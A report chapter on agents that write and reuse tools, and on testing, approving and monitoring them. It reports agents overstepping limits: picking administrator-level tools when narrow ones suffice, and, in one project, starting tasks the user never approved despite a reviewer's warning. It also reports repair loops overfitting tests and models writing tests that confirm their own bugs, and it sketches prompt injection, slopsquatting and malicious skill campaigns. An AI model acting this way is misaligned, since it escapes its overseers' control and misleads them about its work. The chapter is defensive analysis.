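A tool can return the right answer to every ordinary request and still let an attacker read private files or run commands on the company's computers. Everyday use and functional tests often miss such a vulnerability because only an unusual input triggers it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 programming tasks based on vulnerabilities in real software. Agents frequently wrote code that passed the unit tests but left the software open to attack. If an agent saves such code as a tool, the vulnerability, like a logical error, recurs in every later request that uses the tool.

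### Unsafe tools and unsafe uses

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when an agent builds a tool for a harmless request and then meets a riskier one. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different type of vulnerability. During the first task, the agent could write a tool and save it for reuse through MCP. The second task was similar but security-sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the record of the second task and judged whether the agent had behaved safely and, if not, whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the agent used it.

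One pair involved archives, which are single files that bundle many others. The first task was to unpack an archive into a given folder, and the second was to unpack one that an attacker might have prepared. Whoever makes an archive chooses the name and location it records for each file. A simple tool puts each file in its recorded location, which could be outside the intended folder, and could overwrite an important file. A safe tool first checks that every file will end up inside the folder. Both tools would pass a test that used only ordinary archives, because both unpack those correctly.

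The results for all eight models were:

| Model | Unsafe second tasks | Tool itself unsafe | Safe tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
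| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

In the paper's results, the average unsafe rate is 65.5%, and the worst model's rate is 76%. The paper's introduction, however, gives the unsafe rate as "over 76%", and a later survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), repeats that figure.

Each model was tested on only 25 cases, so one case changes a rate by four percentage points and small differences between models mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, but it also judged its own work. The tasks were designed to invite mistakes, so the rates don't show how many everyday tools are unsafe. The experiment also didn't compare these agents with agents that write new code for the second task, and that code might have been just as unsafe.

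These models date from 2025 or earlier. Yang and colleagues provide a newer measurement. Their EVOLVE system, which writes guardrail tools, ran on models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Four outside security researchers inspected 360 of its newly written tools for ten types of weakness and found that 86 (24%) had at least one, even though the prompts had told the models to avoid these ten types. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* also reports that explicit security reminders made a negligible difference on another benchmark of coding agents.

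Auditing the finished code worked better than reminding the model. In EVOLVE, an LLM checks each tool for the ten weaknesses and repairs any it finds, for up to three rounds. The system discards tools that still fail. In a second sample of 360 tools, taken after repair, the researchers found weaknesses in 26, or 7%. The LLM also made mistakes when checking the first sample, missing 12 of the 86 weak tools and wrongly flagging 15 sound ones.

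### What approving a tool leaves open

In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the average unsafe rate would have fallen from 65.5% to 31.0% if reviewers had corrected every unsafe tool and the agents had then used the corrected tools safely. Nearly half of the problem would have remained because the agents also used sound tools in unsafe ways.

In one of the team's more realistic examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from a customer database. The tool deleted names and telephone numbers, as the task required. The agent later used it on medical records that a commercial team was going to analyse, where it left in each patient's age and postcode, which together can identify someone. A reviewer could reasonably have approved this tool for the customer database. In another scenario, an agent is asked to share an event poster through a public link, and then to share a draft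 financial report with the board. A tool that creates public links suits the poster but would expose the report.

Builders can move some of these decisions into the tool. The first tool's specification could limit it to the standard customer table, and its code could reject any table with unfamiliar columns. The agent would get an error if it tried the tool on medical records. The link-sharing tool could require a list of named recipients for anything marked confidential. A reviewer can check rules like these in advance, but they cover only misuses that somebody has foreseen. Shao and colleagues suggest having a second LLM reassess safety each time an agent reuses a tool in a new context, though they did not test this.

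### How a fixed toolset limits prompt injection

An attacker can also cause an unsafe use deliberately through prompt injection, as with the line in the factory's maintenance log that tells the agent to copy the whole database elsewhere. If the agent's only tool is `machines_over_threshold`, it can get a list of machines but can't send any data elsewhere. The planted line could still make it look up the wrong date or give the manager a false answer.

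Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Among other defences, they recommend least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

A prompt injection can influence both which tool an agent calls and what inputs it passes, so how much a fixed toolset limits an attacker depends on everything its tools can do with any input. Suppose the factory adds a tool called `send_report`, which emails any text to any address. An attacker could then get the agent to email them the list of machines. Restricting the tool to addresses in the staff directory would prevent this. Reviewers also have to assess tools together, because a tool that reads confidential records and one that sends messages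 may each look harmless alone, but an agent with both can leak the records.

Now suppose the factory adds `run_command`, which runs any instruction the agent gives it. A reviewer may have read and approved every line of the function, but hasn't seen the instructions the agent will pass to it. The agent can now do anything its account on the computer permits, including copying the database, so the toolset no longer limits the attacker. In practice, this is on-the-fly code generation through a pre-vetted tool. A tool that accepts any database query causes the same problem on a smaller scale, since it can read, and perhaps change, everything in the database that its account can reach.

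A vulnerability can also let a tool do more than intended. The archive tool is meant to place files in only one folder, but if it doesn't check where each file will go, an attacker who supplies the archive can overwrite files elsewhere. The limits of a fixed toolset therefore depend on the quality of its code.

Natanzi and Tang argue for least privilege by reasoning about how access works, and they do not measure how many attacks a fixed toolset prevents. Their argument is strong for actions that no tool can perform, but weaker for harm that an attacker can cause with the tools an agent needs. Developers can also limit access without a fixed toolset by running an agent's newly written code in a sandbox.

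### Agents that choose more access than they need

When a library contains both narrow and broad tools for the same job, safety depends partly on which one the agent picks. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026; not the EVOLVE team) tested this choice in 544 simulated scenarios. In each, an agent received a task and six tools, three with limited access and three with more. For a question about a calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another could also open emails and files. Two LLMs and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so the agent never needed the extra access.

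The simulation made the limited tools fail with temporary problems unrelated to access, such as connection errors. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch tools or stop. The researchers counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a broader tool while it still had a limited one to try.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most models chose broader tools more often when those tools used administrator rights or bypassed safety checks than when they affected extra users or systems.

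Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after trying one limited tool and in another 35 after trying two. The last group is debatable because a person might also try something else after two tools failed, although a connection error doesn't justify using administrator rights.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 85.8% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 21.6%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Instructions to prefer limited tools and retry them before moving to broader ones reduced the rate, though by less once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

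For the factory, the simplest remedy is to leave out the broad tool so the agent cannot choose it. But the agent then has no alternative when a narrow tool is insufficient, so some systems keep a broad fallback. The Amazon agent, for example, writes code when a tool is missing or fails. The experiment suggests that builders should be careful about when they allow the fallback, for instance by requiring several retries after a connection error first.

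### Packages that do not exist

Programs usually rely on packages, collections of ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it sometimes names a package that does not exist. Installing it normally fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name beforehand, so the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

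Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the package names against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. In an earlier study that used the same questions with 2024 models, commercial models invented names in an average of 5.2% of package mentions, and open models in 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the newer group, did about as well as the commercial models.

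All five models invented 104 of the same names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attacks of this kind still seem uncommon. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and one of those packages had a record of malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some registrations may have come from researchers protecting the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

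Churilov tested single answers from models that could not look anything up. An agent with access to a registry could check that a package exists, which should catch many invented names. This check fails once an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists. It is better to check who published the package, when they published it, and whether it does what the code needs.

Saving instructions as reusable skills can spread an invented package name much further than a single answer would. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes the npm name `react-codeshift`, which a model apparently created by combining the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. According to Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, the name first appeared in a batch of 47 LLM-written skills. People copied and translated the skills without checking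 them, and by January 2026 the name was in 237 repositories. Eriksen registered it before an attacker could, and the empty package soon received downloads, some from agents following the instructions.

With a review gate, someone can check each package before a tool enters the library, and the builders can then pin the exact version that the tool uses. When an agent installs packages while handling a request, nobody can check them first, unless its developers restrict it to a list of approved packages. Saving a file without review can spread a mistake widely, as happened when one mistake in a stored file reached all 237 repositories.

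### Malicious tools and skills from public registries

Agents can also take whole tools from the internet, and in a second experiment Shao and colleagues tested whether models notice malicious ones. They hid harmful code in eight popular open-source projects, producing 371 altered copies. They gave each copy as text to six models and asked them to package the project as an MCP tool. The best model refused 27 of the 371 copies (7.28%), and the worst two refused only one each (0.27%).

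The researchers had instructed the models to rely mainly on each project's readme file and to use the code only for reference, which partly explains these low rates. When they told the models to assess safety and refuse unsafe projects, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. Those models evidently could recognise much of the harmful code but did not look for it unprompted. Even with the safety instruction, they packaged almost a third of the malicious projects.

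These models were also from 2025 or earlier, and attacks on public registries have since become a practical problem. In February 2026, researchers uncovered a campaign called ClawHavoc on ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw. The campaign's skills looked like productivity aids but stole passwords and other credentials. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that tools from MCP servers and other outside sources can carry similar hidden code.

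Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *SkillGate* (2026) reports 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHavoc, roughly 20% of the skills listed. *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counting republished copies separately. Its researchers confirmed these by hand but did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. A broader collection of 98,380 public skills included 157 (0.16%) that its compilers judged malicious. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) re-examined those 157 in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and confirmed malicious intent in only 95. The rest were harmless, ambiguous or merely risky.

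Registries increasingly use automated detectors to find malicious skills, and the same team tested six such detectors. The best overall, a set of review instructions for a coding agent, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones when it ran on Qwen3.6. The best detector in use by registries missed 4.9% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Results depended heavily on the model behind the detector. On one set of real skills, a detector's F1 score was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

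When malicious skills are rare, most warnings are false alarms, even with the best detector. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious. The best detector would catch 93 of those but also flag about 6,300 harmless skills, so one or two warnings in a hundred would be real. If 20,000 skills were malicious, as in the highest estimate for ClawHavoc, almost four in five warnings would be real. Users may start ignoring warnings that are nearly always false. One of ClawHub's detectors advised against installing 45.8% of the skills it had scanned.

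Many false alarms came from detectors that flagged any sensitive operation, such as reading a password, even when the skill needed it for its stated purpose. Detectors also sometimes found malicious behaviour but let the skill through, because they rated the behaviour too mild to block or dismissed it in a later review step. A team that vets a few dozen skills for its own library has an easier task than a public registry, because it knows what each skill is for and can investigate every warning.

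Approval can also go out of date. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on another registry, skills.sh. Attackers copied existing skills and published versions that were harmless at first, so a reviewer would have been right to approve them. After the copies had gained many downloads, the attackers added instructions to steal credentials. One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though this count includes repeat installations by the same users.

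A library that stores its own copy of the approved version, instead of fetching the latest one each time, is safe from later malicious changes, but it also misses legitimate security fixes until someone reviews the update. If an approved version turns out to be malicious, removing it from the public registry doesn't remove copies that people have already installed. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft took down the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but anyone who had installed one still had to delete it themselves.

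## How does generated code become an approved tool?

Generated code becomes an approved tool after it passes a series of checks and someone decides to add it to the library. The best-documented example is Amazon's alarm system, for which Kujanpää and colleagues built 44 tools, one for each decision in the written procedure.

The agent handles alarms on an outbound dock, the last stage of a fulfilment centre, where a fault can spread to the rest of the dock within minutes. For each alarm, it makes three to ten decisions, such as what caused the fault and whether an expensive remedy is safe. It then acts, choosing from the 19 actions listed in the procedure, which range from sending an alert to shutting down equipment or changing staffing.

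### From a written procedure to a first draft

One of the 44 decisions is whether the collector belt is empty enough for the agent to reduce staffing. For each quadrant of the belt, the procedure is to average the readings from the five minutes up to that quadrant's latest reading, excluding any that are more than ten minutes old.

People wrote the procedure for other people, who could fill its gaps by looking at the data. *Eluna* (Liu, Sreekar and colleagues, 2026), which describes the larger Amazon system on which this agent builds, explains how to turn such text into something an agent can follow. An LLM extracts the steps from documents and expert interviews and arranges them as a decision graph. The agent then tests the graph on cases with expected outcomes. Experts review the cases where the results differ from those outcomes, and their comments guide corrections until agreement reaches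 a set threshold.

The tool-making pipeline also needs examples of what the live data look like. An agent answers the question for three past cases by writing and running code against the production data sources, and the pipeline marks each answer right or wrong. A trace records the code, the fields and values returned, and the mark. Amazon's builders therefore use on-the-fly code generation to gather the information they need to build a fixed tool.

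Another model, the tool maker, writes a function from the procedure text and the traces. Every tool takes a warehouse, a time and some context, such as local settings. It returns true, false or "no data", along with the measured value, the threshold and a short explanation.

The traces prevent some mistakes. One tool was supposed to return true when there were no violations, but models kept adding a condition that required at least one. When the agent made the same mistake in a trace and the pipeline marked it wrong, the tool maker dropped the condition. Tool makers working from the procedure alone also tended to round a value before comparing it with the threshold, which can change the verdict when the two are close. The code in the traces did not round, so it gave the tool maker a better example.

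### Testing and repairing the draft

The pipeline next runs the draft on 100 to 200 past cases that already have verdicts. To produce these verdicts, experts explained step by step how to reach each one, and the researchers turned the explanations into a program, checked it with the experts, and used it to label the cases.

So a program that produced the right verdicts existed before the tools did. It couldn't do the agent's job because it read complete historical records in a different format, whereas a production tool has to query live sources and handle missing data. But the experts had already settled what each decision meant, which many teams will not have done. Kujanpää and colleagues expect the pipeline to save more work in maintaining tools than in first writing them.

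If the draft fails any cases, a model called the reflector writes a short diagnosis, and the tool maker uses it to rewrite the function. This can happen up to three times. The pipeline stops early if a version passes every case, and otherwise keeps the version that passed the most cases.

Repair made the belt tool's code worse. The first draft was nearly right, but it left out readings taken exactly at the start of the five-minute period, and it failed six cases. By the second round of repair, the tool maker had dropped the five-minute rule and was averaging all readings from the past ten minutes. This version failed fewer cases but no longer followed the procedure.

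For example, suppose every quadrant was 60% full at 9:50, 40% at 9:55 and 20% at 10:00, and the agent asks at 10:00 whether the belt is empty enough. The answer depends on the site's limit.

| Version | Readings it averages | Average | Empty enough if the limit is 25%? | Empty enough if the limit is 35%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedure | 9:55 and 10:00 | 30% | No | Yes |
| First draft | 10:00 only | 20% | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
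| After repair | 9:50, 9:55 and 10:00 | 40% | No | No (wrong) |

The repaired version scores better if more test cases resemble the 25% column than the 35% column. A pipeline that only counts failures can't detect that five minutes had become ten, though a person comparing the code with the procedure could.

This is overfitting to the test cases. To detect it, the pipeline holds out a second set of cases for each decision, about as large as the first, and doesn't use it to write or repair the tool. Kujanpää and colleagues count a tool as fully correct only if it gets every held-out case right. They used the model GLM-4.7 as the tool maker to test how much the trace and the repair rounds each contributed.

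| What the tool maker had | Fully correct tools |
|---|---|
| Procedure text | 75.7% |
| Procedure text and trace | 84.9% |
| Procedure text and repair | 89.3% |
| Procedure text, trace and repair | 94.5% |

A weaker model, Qwen3 235B, reached only 81.1% with both additions. Adding only the trace lowered this model's score from 74.2% to 71.6%. In the cases that got worse, the model had often inferred the data format incorrectly from the trace.

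Even 75.7% is high for first drafts, and the detailed procedure and fixed format probably helped. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a general description of what was needed, so they had to design the tools' inputs and outputs as well as write the code. When GPT-5.1 had one attempt, 16.1% of its tools passed strict tests that included boundary cases.

The 94.5% for the full Amazon pipeline is an average over 30 runs. Every run produced a fully correct tool for 38 of the 44 decisions, and no run did for one decision. Amazon deployed a library with 42 fully correct tools. It also included the other two, because tools that weren't fully correct still got nearly all of their cases right. A tool with known faults can therefore be approved in this system if it is good enough to use.

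Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, left the share of fully correct tools at 94.5%. In separate runs that Amazon did not deploy, the researchers added labelled examples of the unusual cases that tools had been missing, which raised the share to 96.6%. Clarifying the ambiguous part of the procedure then raised it to 99.9%. The researchers chose these changes after seeing which tools failed, so a new procedure would probably not reach 99.9% on the first attempt. But the result suggests that most of the remaining errors came from what people had left out of the procedure and the test data.

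### Shadow running, approval and rollback

Historical cases can't show everything that will happen with live data. Before Amazon promotes a new version of the agent to production, it runs that version on live alarms alongside the current one without affecting what happens on the dock, which is called shadow running. People review the cases where the two versions disagree, though this can't reveal a mistake that both make.

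Once a tool is in service, the system logs the version, inputs and outputs of every call. A monitoring agent reviews the logs in batches for patterns that a single alarm would not reveal, such as a tool that suddenly returns "true" much more often. When it flags a tool, the pipeline generates a corrected version, which must pass the held-out cases and a manual review before it replaces the old one.

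Engineers can switch between versions of a tool by changing a setting, without retraining the agent. If a new version causes trouble, they can switch back, which is called a rollback. When the study appeared, Amazon had used the tools on more than 5,000 production alarms without needing a rollback.

Models do most of the writing, testing and diagnosis, but people write the procedure, specify the logic for the labels, review disagreements during shadow running and approve new versions. Kujanpää and colleagues don't say whether approvers read a version's code or judge it by its results. They keep human review because they cannot guarantee that the automated checks would catch every failure.

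### What changed when the agent used tools

The researchers compared agents with and without tools on 1,500 past alarms. Tools reduced the share of alarms that the agent got wrong from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B, and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. That is roughly 15 fewer wrong results for each model.

The improvement seems to come from the tools, not from the somewhat different training that the agents with tools received. When the researchers switched off the Qwen agent's tools, its accuracy was 96.9%, about the same as the 97.2% of the agent trained without them.

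It is less certain that the agent's actions were better for the dock. For *Eluna*, Liu and colleagues obtained reference answers for alarms by running a program that applied the written procedure. If the answers for these 1,500 alarms came from a similar program, the comparison measures how closely the agent followed the procedure and would not detect mistakes in the procedure itself.

The researchers also read the records of alarms on which agents with and without tools disagreed. They found two recurring failures in the agents that wrote code at run time:

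- The code departed from the procedure, either by using a similar metric or by combining readings where the procedure required a separate check of each item. If three robots have error rates of 1%, 1% and 10% and the limit is 5%, their average of 4% hides the faulty robot.
- The subordinate agent that wrote the code reached the right conclusion but reported it wrongly to the main agent.

Fixed tools removed both failures, but the reporting failure may have had more to do with the format of the answer than with when the code was written. The subordinate agent replied in free text, whereas the tools return only true, false or "no data". An agent that wrote new code but had to reply in that format might also have made fewer reporting mistakes.

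Tools also made the system faster. In production, the median time per alarm fell by 42% with Qwen3 32B, and the average number of tokens the models generated per alarm fell from 14,998 to 6,225. Most of the saving came from the subordinate agent having less code to write. Because a tool's answer is only a few tokens long, the main agent could also call the tools without a subordinate agent. In a controlled test with GLM-4.5-Air, this change reduced the median time by a further 62%.

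Generating the whole library took about 800,000 tokens. The library saves almost 8,800 tokens per alarm, so it would make up for that after about 90 alarms. This estimate leaves out the time experts and engineers spent on the procedure, the labels and the reviews, which probably cost more than the tokens.

### Data faults that fixed tools exposed

The tools and their logs also brought to light three faults in the data sources, all of which existed before the tools did.

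One field had a different data type in the offline test environment than in production, as when one system stores 75 as a number and the other as text. Code written at run time had adapted to the difference without anyone noticing. A fixed tool crashed the same way every time, which led engineers to the mismatch.

This silent adaptation is arguably a strength, because the agent kept handling alarms without waiting for an engineer. But it also hid a fault that might have affected other systems, and an agent that guesses how to interpret changed data will sometimes guess wrong. Amazon's design has some of the benefits of both adapting to faults and exposing them, because the agent falls back on writing code when a tool crashes, and the crash leaves a record for engineers to investigate.

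In another case, the procedure required checking for currently active events, but the data source reported a running total of all events. The tool passed its offline tests, and the problem appeared only in production, when the monitoring agent detected that the tool was returning "true" too often. A larger held-out set of the same historical data would probably not have revealed it.

The remaining fault was the switch from percentages to decimals, which can make a fixed tool return wrong verdicts without crashing. An agent writing fresh code might or might not notice from the values that the unit had changed. The monitoring agent found the fault because the values in the logs had shifted, so logging and monitoring contributed at least as much to the detection as the fixed code did. A team that builds a tool library without logging and monitoring could miss the same fault for a long time.

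Liu and colleagues report a similar experience with about 8,000 alarms at one warehouse. Experts who reviewed the agent's work found that the remaining errors came from gaps in the procedure and faulty data rather than from the agent's reasoning.

All of these results come from one company, and the tool results come from one application. There, the procedure is stable, the same decisions recur thousands of times, and past cases have known verdicts. An agent that answers a different question each time would benefit much less from this pipeline, because it would reuse few of its tools.

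The need for labelled data may be less of an obstacle. With only five labelled cases per decision, 91.8% of the tools made by Claude Opus were fully correct. The researchers also tried a version without labels. Several agents investigate past cases, and an LLM discards any investigation that doesn't follow the procedure. The tool maker then writes ten candidate tools, and a majority vote among the candidates and the remaining investigations replaces the known verdict. This version reached 91.6%, but its score fell by 8.6 percentage points when it used one candidate instead of ten.

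### When the same model writes the code and the tests

Comparing a program's output with known answers catches faults that other automated checks miss. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that puts generated code through a security scan, a syntax check, a trial run and a comparison with known answers. On a benchmark of 400 tasks, all the generated programs passed the syntax check and the trial run, but 16 (4%) gave wrong results that only the comparison with known answers caught.

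If a team has no known answers, it can ask the model that wrote the code to write the tests too. But the model may misunderstand the task in the same way both times. For example, it might miss that the factory's specification counts only values strictly above the threshold.

```python
def exceeded(errors, threshold):
    return errors >= threshold       # wrong: should be >

def test_value_on_threshold():
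    assert exceeded(5, 5) is True    # wrong: should be False
```

The test passes because it contains the same mistake as the function. A reviewer who sees only that all tests passed would trust the tool too much.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for standard programming tasks and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong results. When the models then wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, the tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when the models started a new conversation and saw only the task description.

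Giving the models the description as well as the code hardly helped, which suggests that they relied mainly on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not remove the effect. The researchers excluded easily detected faults, so both detection rates are probably lower than they would be for faulty code in general. Even so, the tests that models wrote without seeing the code missed three quarters of these faults.

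Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, found the same problem with real bugs from Java projects. One function was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if they were stored as different types of object. The buggy version treated such pairs as different. After reading it, a model wrote a test that required this wrong result, so the corrected function would have failed the test.

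Across 11 models, 3.84% of the tests written from buggy code confirmed the bug, compared with 0.46% of those written from the corrected code. Tests written from buggy code were also less likely to expose the bug (2.98%, compared with 8.51%). Better models may not solve this, because the models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also tended to be the most misled by buggy code.

Zhao and colleagues got better results when a model first described what the function was meant to do and then wrote tests from the description alone. The share of tests that confirmed the bug fell to 2.69%, and the share that exposed it rose to 4.50%. The model still had to infer the description from buggy code, so some bugs carried over into it. In supervised tool creation, a specification exists before the code, so a team can have the tests written from it in a separate session. A person can also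 supply a few expected answers, particularly for boundary values, where the specification and the code are most likely to differ.

### Tests through an agent and on the live system

ToolSmith, a system from IBM Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, handles the tests differently. Vakudavathu and colleagues object that nobody validates code generated on the fly, and they call generating it this way "fundamentally insecure" because nothing governs what the model does. They offer no measurements for either claim. Whether the code is insecure also depends on what it can access, which they don't discuss.

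They criticize LLM-written unit tests because a model that doesn't know a company's data will invent test values, such as a customer number that doesn't exist. The tool then finds nothing, and the test reveals little about whether the tool works. ToolSmith writes each test as a plain-language request with a blank for the value, then fills the blank with a real value from the company's system.

An agent in a sandbox receives the request and has to complete it with the new tool. This tests the tool's description as well as its code. A unit test calls the function directly, so it would not catch a misleading description. ToolSmith then checks that the output has the right structure and matches the request. If something is wrong, it sends a diagnosis back to the agent that writes the code.

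Tools that change something, rather than look it up, get an extra check. Suppose the factory's `stop_machine` tool returns "success" when the control system receives the command, even if the machine is still running. ToolSmith works out what should have changed and queries the system to see whether it did. It writes and runs the code for this query on the fly, so the check relies on the technique its designers distrust. The test also needs a safe copy of the system, because testing `stop_machine` on the real one would stop a real machine.

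ToolSmith leaves benchmarking to future work, so there are no results showing how many faulty tools these checks catch. It doesn't describe any human approval either. Still, testing a tool through an agent and confirming that an action took effect would fit easily into a pipeline like Amazon's.

### When a model decides that a tool is ready

*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, which turns the code published with scientific papers into tools. An agent installs the code in a container that it can reset to an earlier state, then writes a function and runs it on one example input. The example has no known answer, so the model judges whether the output is plausible and looks for error messages. If the result fails this check, the model diagnoses the problem, rewrites the function and tries again from a clean container.

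With GPT-4o, ToolMaker produced correct tools for 12 of 15 tasks, at an average cost of $0.94 per tool. OpenHands, a general software-engineering agent, did so for three. The researchers judged correctness with 124 unit tests withheld from ToolMaker, and its tools passed 116 of them.

ToolMaker's failures show the limits of judging tools by plausibility. It accepted a tool for verifying a medical biomarker after one correction, yet the tool failed on both held-out inputs. A tool for predicting protein structure worked on two of three inputs. The third contained a special symbol for a hidden part of the protein, and the example ToolMaker had used to build the tool did not. When the researchers added the symbol to the example and ran ToolMaker again, the new tool passed every test. The example was therefore part of the specification, and a person had to choose it. Wölflein and colleagues warn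 that even their tests don't guarantee correctness, and that experts need to validate tools for uses such as clinical research.

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model as a critic. When the agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, it writes a ticket describing the problem, and a separate build loop takes over. The loop is isolated from the original task, so failed drafts don't fill the agent's working context. A model writes the code and a test script together, a sandbox runs the tests, and the critic reviews the code and results. The tool enters the library only if the tests pass and the critic approves. Otherwise, the model receives the critic's comments and tries again.

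The same model writes the code and the tests in one go, so both can easily reflect the same misunderstanding. The critic provides a partly independent check. On 959 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, the agent scored 69.1% with the build loop but no critic, 77.3% with the critic, and 83.2% when the system also merged similar tools and removed poor ones between tasks. These scores measure correct answers, so they don't show how many faulty tools the critic let through.

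The build loop runs while the agent handles a request, and no person approves a tool before the agent uses it. A review gate can therefore operate at run time if every reviewer is a program. A mistake on an exam-style question does little harm, but review without a person would be harder to justify for a tool that can stop a machine.

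## Where should people review generated code?

People can review an agent's work when someone writes the specification, when the agent proposes a plan, when a new tool is ready, each time the agent acts, or afterwards in the logs. These points differ in what the reviewer sees and how often someone has to stop other work to review.

| Review point | What the reviewer sees | What they can catch | What they will miss | How often |
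|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rule the code must follow | A wrong or missing definition, such as whose "yesterday" counts | Mistakes in the code | Once per tool, and when the rule changes |
| Agent's plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A misunderstood request, a needless or risky step | Coding errors, departures from the plan | Once per request |
| New tool | Code, tests and permissions | Logical errors, security weaknesses, duplicates | A wrong choice of tool or input later, changes in the data | Once per tool, and when it changes |
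| Each execution | The code or action, with its actual inputs | A harmful action before it happens | Patterns across requests, subtle errors if time is short | Several times per request |
| Sample of logs | What ran, with inputs and results | Repeated errors, drifting data, poor tool choices | Anything outside the sample; any harm has already happened | On a schedule |

### Specifications and plans

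A mistake in the specification is easy to correct before anyone has written code. It is harder to spot afterwards, because the code may match the specification.

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine of their own projects, from a Fortran solver to technical books. A coding agent had to write a specification, a plan and a task list, and get the user's approval for each before moving on. A separate AI reviewer checked each document against a fixed list of defects. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the first review found a defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. The most common problems in specifications were technical claims without evidence and success criteria too subjective to test. In task lists, the most common problem was a test that nobody could run as written.

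Abdo and Brom could not establish how many of these defects were real. The reviewer was told to expect no defects most of the time, yet it gave a clean report in only 5 of 111 reviews, so it may have been too strict.

Reviewing every plan interrupts someone for each request. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent asks the user a question only when a plan leaves a consequential choice open. The factory's agent would ask which time zone "yesterday" refers to, but not which table to read first. Many developers seem to want something similar. In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to notice the ambiguity.

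An approved plan is also poor evidence of what the agent then did. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely watched their agents work and often treated the plan as a faithful account of that work. In one of Abdo and Brom's projects, the agent asked whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took a vague reply as consent, and added four tasks to a list the user had already approved. The AI reviewer warned that nobody had approved the new tasks, but the agent edited them and started them within two minutes anyway. The authors later ordered it to undo the work. The agent could start the tasks because the approval rule was only an instruction to the model. Software that refused to run any task the user had not approved would have stopped it.

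### How many reviews each design needs

The Amazon alarm system gives a sense of the numbers. Kujanpää and colleagues report that it has used its tools on more than 5,000 alarms, with three to ten decisions per alarm. If the agent wrote new code for every decision and a person had to inspect all of it, the number of programs to inspect would be between

5,000 × 3 = 15,000 and 5,000 × 10 = 50,000.

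With the tool library, people review each of the 44 tools once, and again whenever it changes. Each tool would need about 340 reviews for the total to reach 15,000. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the code-writing agent took 10 to 20 turns per decision and could run code in many of them.

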